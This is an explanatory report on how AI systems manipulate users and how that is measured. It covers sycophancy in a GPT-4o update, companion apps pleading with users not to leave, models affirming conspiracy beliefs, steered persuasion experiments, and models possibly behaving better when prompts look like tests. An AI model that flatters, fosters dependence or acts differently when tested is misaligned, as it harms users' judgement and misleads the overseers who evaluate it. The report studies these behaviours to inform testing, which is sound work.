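In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the updated model was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

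The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the formal tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

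OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. Fortune (2025) reported a hacker's unverified claim that changes to the system prompt had contributed. Even so, the episode is good evidence that training can push a model away from what its developer wants, since OpenAI's published guidelines said the model should not be sycophantic. The episode also supports Williams and colleagues' basic claim with evidence from real users, though not their finding about targeting. The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to act within days. If the model had flattered only the people who responded well to it, its ratings would have looked just as good and far fewer people would have noticed.

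### What users reward

Ordinary models are sycophantic too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test, detailed in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Reddit voters can be wrong, but a system that sides with the user in about half of these cases is probably not judging each one on its merits.

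In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of messages. Some talked with a version about as sycophantic as commercial products, and the rest with a version that wasn't sycophantic. People who talked with the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The researchers didn't check whether anyone later apologised.

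The same people rated the sycophantic model's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. A company choosing between the two versions on users' ratings would have released the sycophantic one. Users can't be relied on to correct for this, since they are unlikely to notice sycophancy, according to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). The paper also cites a finding that training models to be warm and empathetic makes them more sycophantic and less reliable. A developer who only wants a friendlier model could therefore make it more sycophantic.

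The effects may grow with use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end of one study, which lasted three weeks, people who talked with a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives. Given a choice of styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, even though they did not think its advice was better.

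*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic and academic collaborators, is the largest study of real conversations. It used AI classifiers to look for the potential for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A conversation has this potential if it could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to adopt value judgements that are not their own or act against their values. This covers more than manipulation and includes, for example, people who ask the chatbot to write every message they send to a partner.

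Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. When beliefs were at risk, it was usually because the chatbot agreed sycophantically with the user, and rarely because it made things up. In some conversations, the user kept asking for confirmation that they were the target of a conspiracy, and the chatbot gave it for dozens of exchanges.

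In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that didn't reflect their values, and many of those users said they regretted it. Ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harms that users notice.

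Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would reward such replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowerment. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. This limits how far Williams and colleagues' results apply to commercial training, because a preference model trained to reward honesty and harmlessness did not favour such replies in the way that raw user ratings seem to. But it didn't penalise them either, so training with it would have done little to reduce them. The prompts were artificial, and the study covers only one company's models.

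### When a system can change what people want

Better measures of satisfaction, such as asking people months later whether they are glad they took the advice, do not solve the problem if the system has changed what they are glad about. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this difficulty mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A reward function normally gives each outcome a fixed score. In their model, the score depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes current beliefs, preferences and emotions, and the AI's actions can change that state.

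One of their examples is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. He is sincerely pleased with the change and scores each later one at +100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore convert him.

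Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him in this case. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracies indefinitely. A therapy chatbot that followed a patient's initial preferences would encourage whatever unhealthy habits of thought he endorsed at the start, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find flaws in each. Some reward undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that in many situations the system may do nothing.

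We can't tell from the scores alone whether an influence is bad. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons, which a child dislikes at first and later loves, the same scores would describe good teaching. So once a system can change what people want, satisfying those wants no longer shows that it behaves well. The high ratings from Claude users who had adopted false beliefs may be an example of this.

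However, some manipulation doesn't depend on perspective. Telling a customer that a failed booking succeeded is deception whatever she later comes to want. Definitions based on the method of influence, like that of El-Sayed and colleagues, can be used to identify it without deciding which of her preferences count. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of how to weigh past and future preferences. Their argument counts most strongly against the idea that a developer could avoid manipulation by making user satisfaction the only goal and measuring it well.

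### How companions respond to goodbyes

Some real companion apps behave like the one in Case B, which begs a lonely man not to go to bed. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Five of the apps responded manipulatively to an average of 37.4% of the goodbyes, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common manipulative reply was a complaint that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies suggested that the companion would suffer, or described it physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

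To see whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. They stayed for 42 seconds if the chatbot said it existed solely for them and begged them not to leave, and for 98 seconds if it said it wanted to tell them one more thing. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and did not report enjoying the extra conversation. Guilt had no measurable effect, though it might with a companion that someone has known for months. The study shows that the tactics can keep someone new to a chatbot talking for another minute or so, but not that they can keep a lonely user up for an hour.

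In a further experiment, 1,137 people read the chatbot's replies and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The plea raised that likelihood from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale. The promise of one more thing, which had kept people longest, did not raise it. A company that wanted both longer conversations and loyal customers would therefore do better with the promise than with the plea, and a training process that rewarded both would probably favor the promise too. Commercial pressure may reduce the crudest manipulation while encouraging forms that users don't mind or don't notice.

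The study does not show why the apps behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues suspect a commercial motive, because most of the apps earn more when people stay longer. The study found no manipulation by Flourish, which fits that explanation, but Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in more than its business model. Several of the others offer huge numbers of characters, and users write many of the characters on Character.ai. A clingy reply could come from a character description, from fiction in the model's training data, from training that rewarded long conversations or from a company's instructions.

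### Learned, designed or ordered

A tester with enough access could partly separate these causes. If a companion still pleads after the tester removes the system prompt and the character description, the model has learned to plead. If it stops, the instructions were at least part of the cause, even if they didn't mention pleading, just as the system prompt in Case A didn't mention deadlines. A developer can sometimes fix a behaviour without changing its cause. For example, OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's learned sycophancy within hours by rewriting its system prompt.

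The way a company earns money can affect all three. The table shows plausible effects, few of which anyone has documented.

| Source of income | Learned in training | Designed in by the company | Ordered in a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Rewarding good ratings and return visits favours flattery | Characters that seem hurt when users leave | "Discourage people from cancelling" |
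| Advertising | Rewarding long or frequent conversations favours hooks and dependence | Features that prolong conversations, or adverts that resemble advice | "Recommend the sponsor's product" |
| Sales commissions | Rewarding purchases favours false urgency | A sales routine that hides cheaper options | "Close the sale today" |

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion AI, distinguishes harms that researchers have observed from those they infer from business incentives, and treats the second kind as hypotheses to check. There is some evidence that manipulation can keep users engaged. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI use, cites a finding that conversations tend to continue when chatbots endorse users' delusions. This is only a correlation, and people with strong delusions may talk for longer anyway.

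Subscriptions probably give companies the best reason not to manipulate users, because a customer who feels manipulated can cancel. This protection is weak when people like being flattered or have become dependent on the product. With advertising, the company sells its users' attention to advertisers, who are its paying customers. Commissions create the most direct incentive to manipulate, since the seller earns as soon as the customer buys and may never deal with her again.

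Advertising in chatbots is now a large business. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. By 21 October it was expanding them to a total of 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The adverts were already bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. They appear only on the free plan and the cheaper Go subscription.

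OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once said it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, published in January 2026. That month, the company promised to label adverts, keep them separate from the chatbot's answers and not let them influence those answers. It repeated the promise in October when it announced image adverts, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. If OpenAI keeps the promise, advertisers cannot pay for a recommendation in an ordinary answer. But the company would still have an incentive to reward engagement in training, because it would earn more when people on the cheaper plans used ChatGPT more.

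The separation will be harder to maintain as adverts become more conversational. Reuters reports that in September OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wants "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers. A sponsored agent that talks with customers is close to the shopping assistant in Case A. Advertisers can also now send OpenAI data on which adverts led to sales, as is common in online advertising. Nothing in these reports suggests that OpenAI trains its models on the data. If a company did train a sales agent to maximise purchases, then, as in the approval example, training would reward the agent for finding the few customers on whom a false deadline works and being honest with everyone else. The reward would come from purchases instead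 of thumbs-up.

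## How is manipulation measured, and what do the measurements show?

Researchers measure manipulation mainly by sending models fixed prompts, having models talk with simulated users, running experiments with people, or analysing logs of real conversations. They have found that widely used models produce manipulative replies under some conditions, but reported rates range from about half of replies to fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Most of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers asked the models and what they counted.

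| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Manipulative cues in replies, cheaply and across many models | Whether the replies influence anyone, and tactics that appear later in a conversation |
| Simulated users | Tactics that develop over several exchanges, including ones too harmful to try on people | How real people respond |
| Experiments with people | Changes in beliefs and behaviour, compared with a control group | Serious harm, and effects that take months |
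| Conversation logs | What happens in ordinary use, including rare cases | What users did afterwards, and what they would have done without the system |

### Fixed prompts

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, all now old, with 660 prompts and used three of those models to judge all the replies. The prompts cover six kinds of "dark pattern": favouring the developer's own products, fostering friendship to keep the user coming back, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text the user wanted rephrased. On average, the pattern being tested appeared in 48% of replies, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Changing a text's meaning was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy was the least common, at 13%.

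The 48% does not mean that these models manipulated their users half the time. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to elicit dark patterns, and some of what they counted is only doubtfully manipulation. In one prompt, a user who has had a rough day and has nobody to talk to asks the model to chat for a while, and adds that they could really use a friend. A reply that fosters a sense of friendship counts against the model, although the user asked for exactly that. Producing harmful content on request may endanger somebody, but it does not manipulate the person who requested it. (Leaving that category out barely changes the average, which falls to 47%.)

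*DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, extended the method to nearly 40 newer models and 2,088 test cases in Chinese and English. The average rate was 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. The categories, prompts and judges all changed from the older test, so comparing the two averages can't establish whether models have improved. Fostering friendship remained common, at more than 70% in both languages, while posing as a person fell from 35% in the older test to between 2% and 4%.

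Liu and colleagues also left out replies in which a model refused to answer on safety grounds. If a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts and shows a dark pattern in 15 of the other 50 replies, its rate is 30% by this method, but 15% if refusals count as good behaviour. The method therefore makes cautious models look worse than they are, and a ranking based on it could mislead a buyer.

Researchers usually send these prompts through an API, which gives programmers access to the model without the product built around it. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the private system prompts of commercial chatbots. A tester who queried the model behind the shopping assistant in Case A might never see a false deadline, because the pressure to sell came from the seller's system prompt. The title of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) states the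 general problem. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the API with the chatbot interface in 20-turn conversations about delusional and conspiratorial ideas, and notes that researchers almost never test the interfaces people use. The remedy is to test the finished product, including its system prompt, as well as the model.

Fixed prompts are still useful for comparing versions of a model, since a developer can run the same 660 prompts on each in an afternoon. They are much less useful for estimating how often a system manipulates people in ordinary use.

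### Simulated users

Some manipulation tactics take more than one reply. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, each in 1,000 conversations of four exchanges with a user simulated by GPT-4o. In one example scenario, a person who is about to retire and understands little about finance cannot decide between safe deposits and riskier investments. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, and the researchers added up the scores.

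Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4, which is about as capable, scored lower, so highly capable models are not necessarily highly manipulative. The crudest tactics, such as flatly denying facts, never appeared in the 13,000 conversations, while flattery was among the most common. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence tended to appear in later exchanges, where a single-prompt test would have missed them.

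Each scenario gives the assistant a hidden instruction stating its main objective, so these scores do not show how the models behave without one. When told to pursue a particular outcome, such as keeping the user talking, DeepSeek-V3.2 encouraged dependence more and used more emotional blackmail. Similar instructions had almost no effect on how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4.

Yue and colleagues also measured how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement. The user resisted less in more manipulative conversations, with a correlation of about −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This figure may overstate the relationship. The same model simulated the user and judged the conversations, and it may have rated the user as less resistant because it had detected a tactic such as emotional blackmail. The researchers also averaged the results for each model within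 each type of scenario before calculating the correlation, which removes much of the variation between individual conversations.

Real people respond less predictably than simulated users. Emotional blackmail was most strongly associated with lost resistance among the simulated users, but in the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, guilt had no measurable effect on how long people stayed. Yue and colleagues accept that simulated users may lack the irrationality and complex resistance of real ones.

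A better simulation would start from records of how real people resist manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* classifies users' responses to a manipulative assistant. Some people point out flaws in its reasoning without accusing it of anything, some ask outright whether it has a hidden agenda, and others refuse one suggestion or tell it to drop a line of argument. Testers could check whether their simulated users do these things about as often as people do.

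Simulated conversations are most convincing when the question concerns only the model's behaviour, such as whether it will try to persuade someone of something plainly harmful when instructed to. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every such request, including on subjects like torture and human trafficking, without any trick to get round its safeguards. They report that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied 35% of the time, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed below 10%. Gemini 3 Pro's result is worrying even without a real person in the conversation, but it doesn't show whether the attempts would succeed.

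### An experiment with 10,101 people

Testing whether manipulation succeeds requires human participants. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, recruited 10,101 people for nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). They also tested Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model or turned over cards containing written arguments, and gave their view again. Finally, the researchers offered them ways to act on it:

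- In the policy studies, people could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus (£3 in the UK) to support a campaign group.
- In the finance studies, people divided a hypothetical £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then stake a further £1 bonus on their choice, and could ask to talk to a financial adviser.
- In the health studies, people chose between two food supplements, one stronger but with more side effects. They could then give up part of their bonus for a trial supply, and could ask to consult a health adviser.

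The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as the researchers explained to participants at the end.

The model had a covert goal in both AI conditions, such as getting the participant to favour the risky fund, but only the explicit steering condition included instructions to use manipulative cues.

The control cards were one-sided too. Someone whose cards supported a policy read six arguments for it and none against. The comparison therefore shows how much more a conversation with the AI influences people than one-sided cards do, rather than the AI's whole influence. The AI's effects would probably have looked larger if the control group had read balanced information or nothing.

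The table gives the main results as shares, calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' figures. People "strengthened" their view if they began neutral or on the side the model or cards favoured and moved at least half the remaining distance towards the end of the scale. They "switched" if they began on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Cards | AI, non-explicit steering | AI, explicit steering |
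|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

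Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 20% of customers buy a product without talking to an AI and 30% buy it after talking to one. The odds of buying are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 without the AI and 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43 with it, so the odds ratio is 0.43 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.7. The share of customers who buy is 50% higher with the AI, but a reader could mistake the odds ratio for a 70% increase.

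In the real figures, too, the odds ratio is larger than the proportional rise in the share. Under explicit steering, the share of people who switched views on policy rose from 31% to 49%, an increase of more than half, while the odds ratio is 2.10. The two measures are closer when an event is rare. For donations, the odds ratio is 1.25 and the share rose by about a fifth.

In finance and policy, the AI had a larger effect than the cards on both measures of belief. In finance, people also staked more money after talking to the AI than after reading the cards. In policy, about 40% of people signed a petition after talking to the AI, compared with 34% after reading the cards, but the difference in donations could easily be due to chance. In health, neither AI condition had a detectable effect on what people did. Explicit steering got more people to switch supplements than the cards did, but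 non-explicit steering strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. This is true relative to the control group, which read cards, but the cards' effects differed greatly. The health cards, which gave reviews by other users, strengthened the views of 58% of people, while the finance cards, which gave analysts' opinions, strengthened those of only 17%. Without the comparison to the control group, explicit steering strengthened more people's views in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The researchers acknowledge that the more effective health cards may explain part of the difference. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safeguards made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

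This experiment therefore does not show that health is a safe topic. A more informative design would add a second control group that receives balanced information, and would use the same style of card for every topic.

### More cues without more influence

A model judge checked all of Gemini's replies about public policy for eight manipulative cues. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and "othering" (attributing bad qualities to an out-group or unfairly blaming it).

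Manipulative cues were more than three times as common when the model was instructed to manipulate people as in the other AI condition, but none of the policy outcomes differed detectably between the two conditions. The lack of a detectable gain in persuasion fits the evidence from the large persuasion experiments, in which the number of factual claims seemed to matter most.

The instruction did seem to help in finance and health, where explicit steering strengthened more people's views than non-explicit steering did. In health, it also got more people to switch. But Akbulut and colleagues did not count cues in those studies, because they had checked the judge's accuracy only on policy conversations. Their evidence that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy therefore comes mostly from policy.

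They also found that, in the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had used othering or cast doubt on other sources of information. The model may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting, so these correlations don't show that guilt backfires. The researchers also made many comparisons without adjusting for the number, so some of the correlations may be due to chance. An experiment that randomly assigned the model a single cue to use, or none, would be a much better test of each cue's effect.

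Product testers should measure both a system's use of manipulative cues and its influence on people. A system that uses few cues may still influence people strongly, and a failed attempt to frighten them is still a process harm.

The 8.8% also comes from a model with a covert goal, so it doesn't show how often Gemini manipulates people unasked. The best clue to that rate comes from a separate set of conversations with simulated participants. The judge found cues in 1.9% of replies when the researchers told the model only to help the participant reach a decision, compared with 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 64.5% under explicit steering. Giving the model a covert goal therefore raised the rate nearly twelvefold, even without any instruction to manipulate. The simulated rates were also more than twice as high as the rates with real people, which is another reason not to rely on simulation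 alone.

### Countries and languages

Results from one country may not apply in another. Indian participants differed detectably from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to sign up for something or part with money. British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of the 12 comparisons that Akbulut and colleagues tabulate.

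These figures show that people in different countries responded differently to one-sided persuasion in general, so a test on British and American volunteers is a poor guide to a product's effects in India. They don't show whether Indians are more or less susceptible to AI manipulation, because the comparisons pool all three conditions, including the people who only read cards. The policies, funds and bonus values also differed between countries. Measuring susceptibility to the AI itself would require comparing the AI with the control cards within each country, and then comparing those differences across countries.

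A model's behaviour can also vary with language. In Liu and colleagues' test, Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, fostered friendship in 87% of its Chinese replies and 96% of its English ones, and Chinese models generally behaved worse in English. Claude models were about equally consistent in both. Developers can address much of this by testing in each language they sell in, with scenarios written locally instead of translated.

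### What conversation logs add

Researchers can measure how often something happens in ordinary use only by studying logs. In the best example so far, Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300, which is too rare for an experiment of ordinary size to detect.

Averages over all conversations can hide which subjects carry the most risk. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, where there was hardly any risk of disempowerment. If a company's customers start using its chatbot more for programming, its average rate will fall even though people who ask about their relationships are no safer. Logs are more informative when researchers report each subject separately, as Sharma and colleagues do.

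Logs also end when the user leaves. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone may act on a chatbot's advice, regret it, and never return to say so. Logs have no control group either, so nobody can tell from them alone whether a user who quarrelled with his brother would have done so anyway. Companies could reduce the first problem by following up with a random sample of consenting users some weeks later to ask what they did after the conversation.

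### When the judge is a model

Researchers use models to check conversations for manipulation because there are too many for people to read. A model judge can miss manipulative replies or flag honest ones. Its sensitivity is the share of manipulative replies it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest replies it doesn't flag. If manipulation is rare enough, most of the replies that even a good judge flags will be honest.

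Suppose 1% of replies are manipulative, and a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 10,000 replies:

- 100 are manipulative, and the judge flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are honest, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 495.
- The judge flags 585 replies in total, of which 90 (about 15%) are truly manipulative.

Someone who counted every flagged reply as manipulative would put the rate at 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. If the true rate were one in 1,300, as Sharma and colleagues found for severe distortion of beliefs, little more than 1% of this judge's flags would be correct.

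The numbers in the example are realistic. On clear examples, Akbulut and colleagues' judge had a sensitivity of 93.8%, and 92.8% of its flags were correct. Together with its overall accuracy of 94.8%, these figures imply a specificity of about 95%. Most of its flags were correct only because nearly 40% of the examples contained the cue. If only 1% had contained it, about one flag in six would have been correct.

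A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

In the worked example this gives (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 0.01, or 1%, as it should. Applied to Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies, the formula reduces the 30.3% only slightly, to 29%, but nearly halves the 8.8%, to about 5%. The 5% is rough because the error rates come from a separate set of examples for each cue, while a reply counts as manipulative if it contains any of the eight. The judge also flagged only 1.9% of the replies in the simulated conversations where the model was just helping, so its false alarm rate there was at most 1.9%. With lower false alarm rates, the corrected figure could be as high as 9%. All of the replies flagged in those helping conversations could also be false alarms.

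The correction doesn't help when people disagree about what counts as manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues put together a harder set of borderline replies, on which the judge agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Experts who labelled a small number of these replies agreed with the judge more than with the lay raters, and the researchers take this as a sign that the judge's ratings reflect something stable. But the experts' agreement with the judge was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is weak support for the judge and suggests that the borderline cases have no agreed answer yet.

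Agreement also varies with the kind of cue. In Kran and colleagues' study, the judges' agreement with humans on a similar scale was at least 0.90 for harmful content, but ranged from 0.27 to 0.73 for sycophancy, depending on which model was judging. The Gemini judge was more lenient than the other judges towards Gemini models when rating whether they favoured their own brand.

Using several judges helps with both bias and false alarms. Liu and colleagues had three models vote, sent the cases where all three disagreed to human experts, and had experts check about 23% of the data. If three judges like the one in the example made their mistakes independently and the majority decided, about 58% of flags would be correct instead of 15%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. People should therefore check a random sample of the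 flagged replies, and also a sample of the unflagged ones to find what the judge misses. Someone accusing a company of manipulation cannot tolerate many false alarms, but a developer comparing two versions of a chatbot can, as long as both versions produce about the same number.

### Serious harm, slow harm and recognisable tests

Legislators worry most about serious harm, but ethical rules prevent researchers from causing it, so nobody can run an experiment in which a chatbot talks people out of their savings. Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' studies risked a few pounds at most. A tactic that works when a £1 bonus is at stake may fail when somebody's pension is at stake, or may work better on a person who is frightened.

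King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. King describes the company's method as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but notes that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. That caveat is more reliable than the description. For now, the best remedy is to combine methods. A small-stakes experiment can show whether a tactic works on people, tests with simulated users can show whether the model would use it when the stakes are high, and logs can show whether this is happening in practice. No single method proves serious harm, but the evidence would be hard to dismiss if all three agreed.

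Emotional dependency is harder to study because it develops over months. The conversations in Yue and colleagues' study lasted four exchanges, and De Freitas and colleagues' participants talked with a companion for 15 minutes. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues is long for this field. Akbulut and colleagues did not study companionship or mental health, so we can learn little from their results about the lonely man in Case B. Logs can cover a year of his conversations, but we can't tell from them whether the companion made him lonelier or he talked to it more because he was already getting lonelier.

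The most informative study would randomly assign volunteers to different versions of the same AI companion for six months or more, such as one that pleads when they leave and one that says good night. Researchers would measure sleep, time spent with other people and how hard the volunteers find it to stop using the companion, and would withdraw anyone who was getting worse. The study would be slow, and the model might be obsolete by the time it ended, but later models would probably still use the tactic, so the results on pleading would still be useful.

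Finally, a model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test, and benchmark prompts often do. In one of Kran and colleagues' prompts, the user suggests that the Earth is flat and asks whether "they" might be hiding something, which few people would ask in ordinary use. The prompts are also public, so developers may train on them, by accident or on purpose. Kran and colleagues suggest doing so to remove dark patterns. This may well improve the models, but a good score on those prompts would then no longer show that a model behaves well elsewhere.

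Reading the model's private reasoning, as Yue and colleagues' judge did, helps only if that reasoning accurately reflects why the model acts as it does. A safer approach is to make the test hard for the model to distinguish from ordinary use. Testers can keep some prompts unpublished, begin conversations with messages that real users have agreed to share, and run them through the same app that customers use. They can then compare the results with logs of real conversations on the same subjects. If a companion chatbot pleads with one user in a thousand during testing but one in fifty in the logs, the test has failed to predict its behavior in ordinary use, whatever the reason.

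## Can a system be trained and tested so that it reliably does not manipulate?

Developers can train a system to manipulate people much less often, but no current method can guarantee that it never will. Training works best against tactics that somebody thought to look for. Tests can show that manipulation is rare under the conditions tested, but a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day could still manipulate people in thousands of them. Anyone who can download a model can also retrain it, which could undo its developer's work to prevent manipulation.

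### Written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document describing how their models should behave, and use it to guide training. The current version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026 and rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (listed in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*).

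OpenAI's updated Model Spec criticises models that optimise for "immediate approval", in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. It is equally critical of models that privately decide what a user "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it, but it should leave the decision to him.

Several of the examples concern hidden influence. If a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, the model should give him both sides' arguments unless he explicitly requests a partisan view, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. It may not slant its answer toward what it thinks he would like to hear. When helping someone compare job offers, the model may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but only if it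 shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them (Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026)). Another example concerns deceiving people other than the user. If a model is told to get a $150 airline fee waived by any means and learns that the airline makes exceptions only for the bereaved, it must not invent a death in the family.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on rules. Anthropic thinks clear rules are more predictable and easier to test, but that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. It therefore keeps a few "hard constraints" for the highest stakes and otherwise tries to teach good values. The constitution's standard of honesty is stricter than most people's and rules out even white lies, such as saying one loves a disappointing gift. It also tells Claude to influence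 people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. Companies that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not have it manipulate users against their interests by creating false urgency, making threats or exploiting emotions.

A specific rule, such as "Never state a deadline that is missing from the product data", is easy to test but prevents only one manipulative tactic. A general principle, such as "Respect the customer's judgement", covers tactics nobody has listed, but two testers may disagree about whether a model complied. A developer probably needs specific rules for tactics that are almost always wrong and general principles for the rest.

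A developer's published rule is weak evidence of how its model behaves. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect its new Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. Where possible, a model from the same company also judged the replies, which makes it harder to attribute a low score to a judge's bias against the company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% adherence to Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% to OpenAI's, with lower scores on some important rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, and prompts aimed at particular rules don't show how often a model breaks them in ordinary use.

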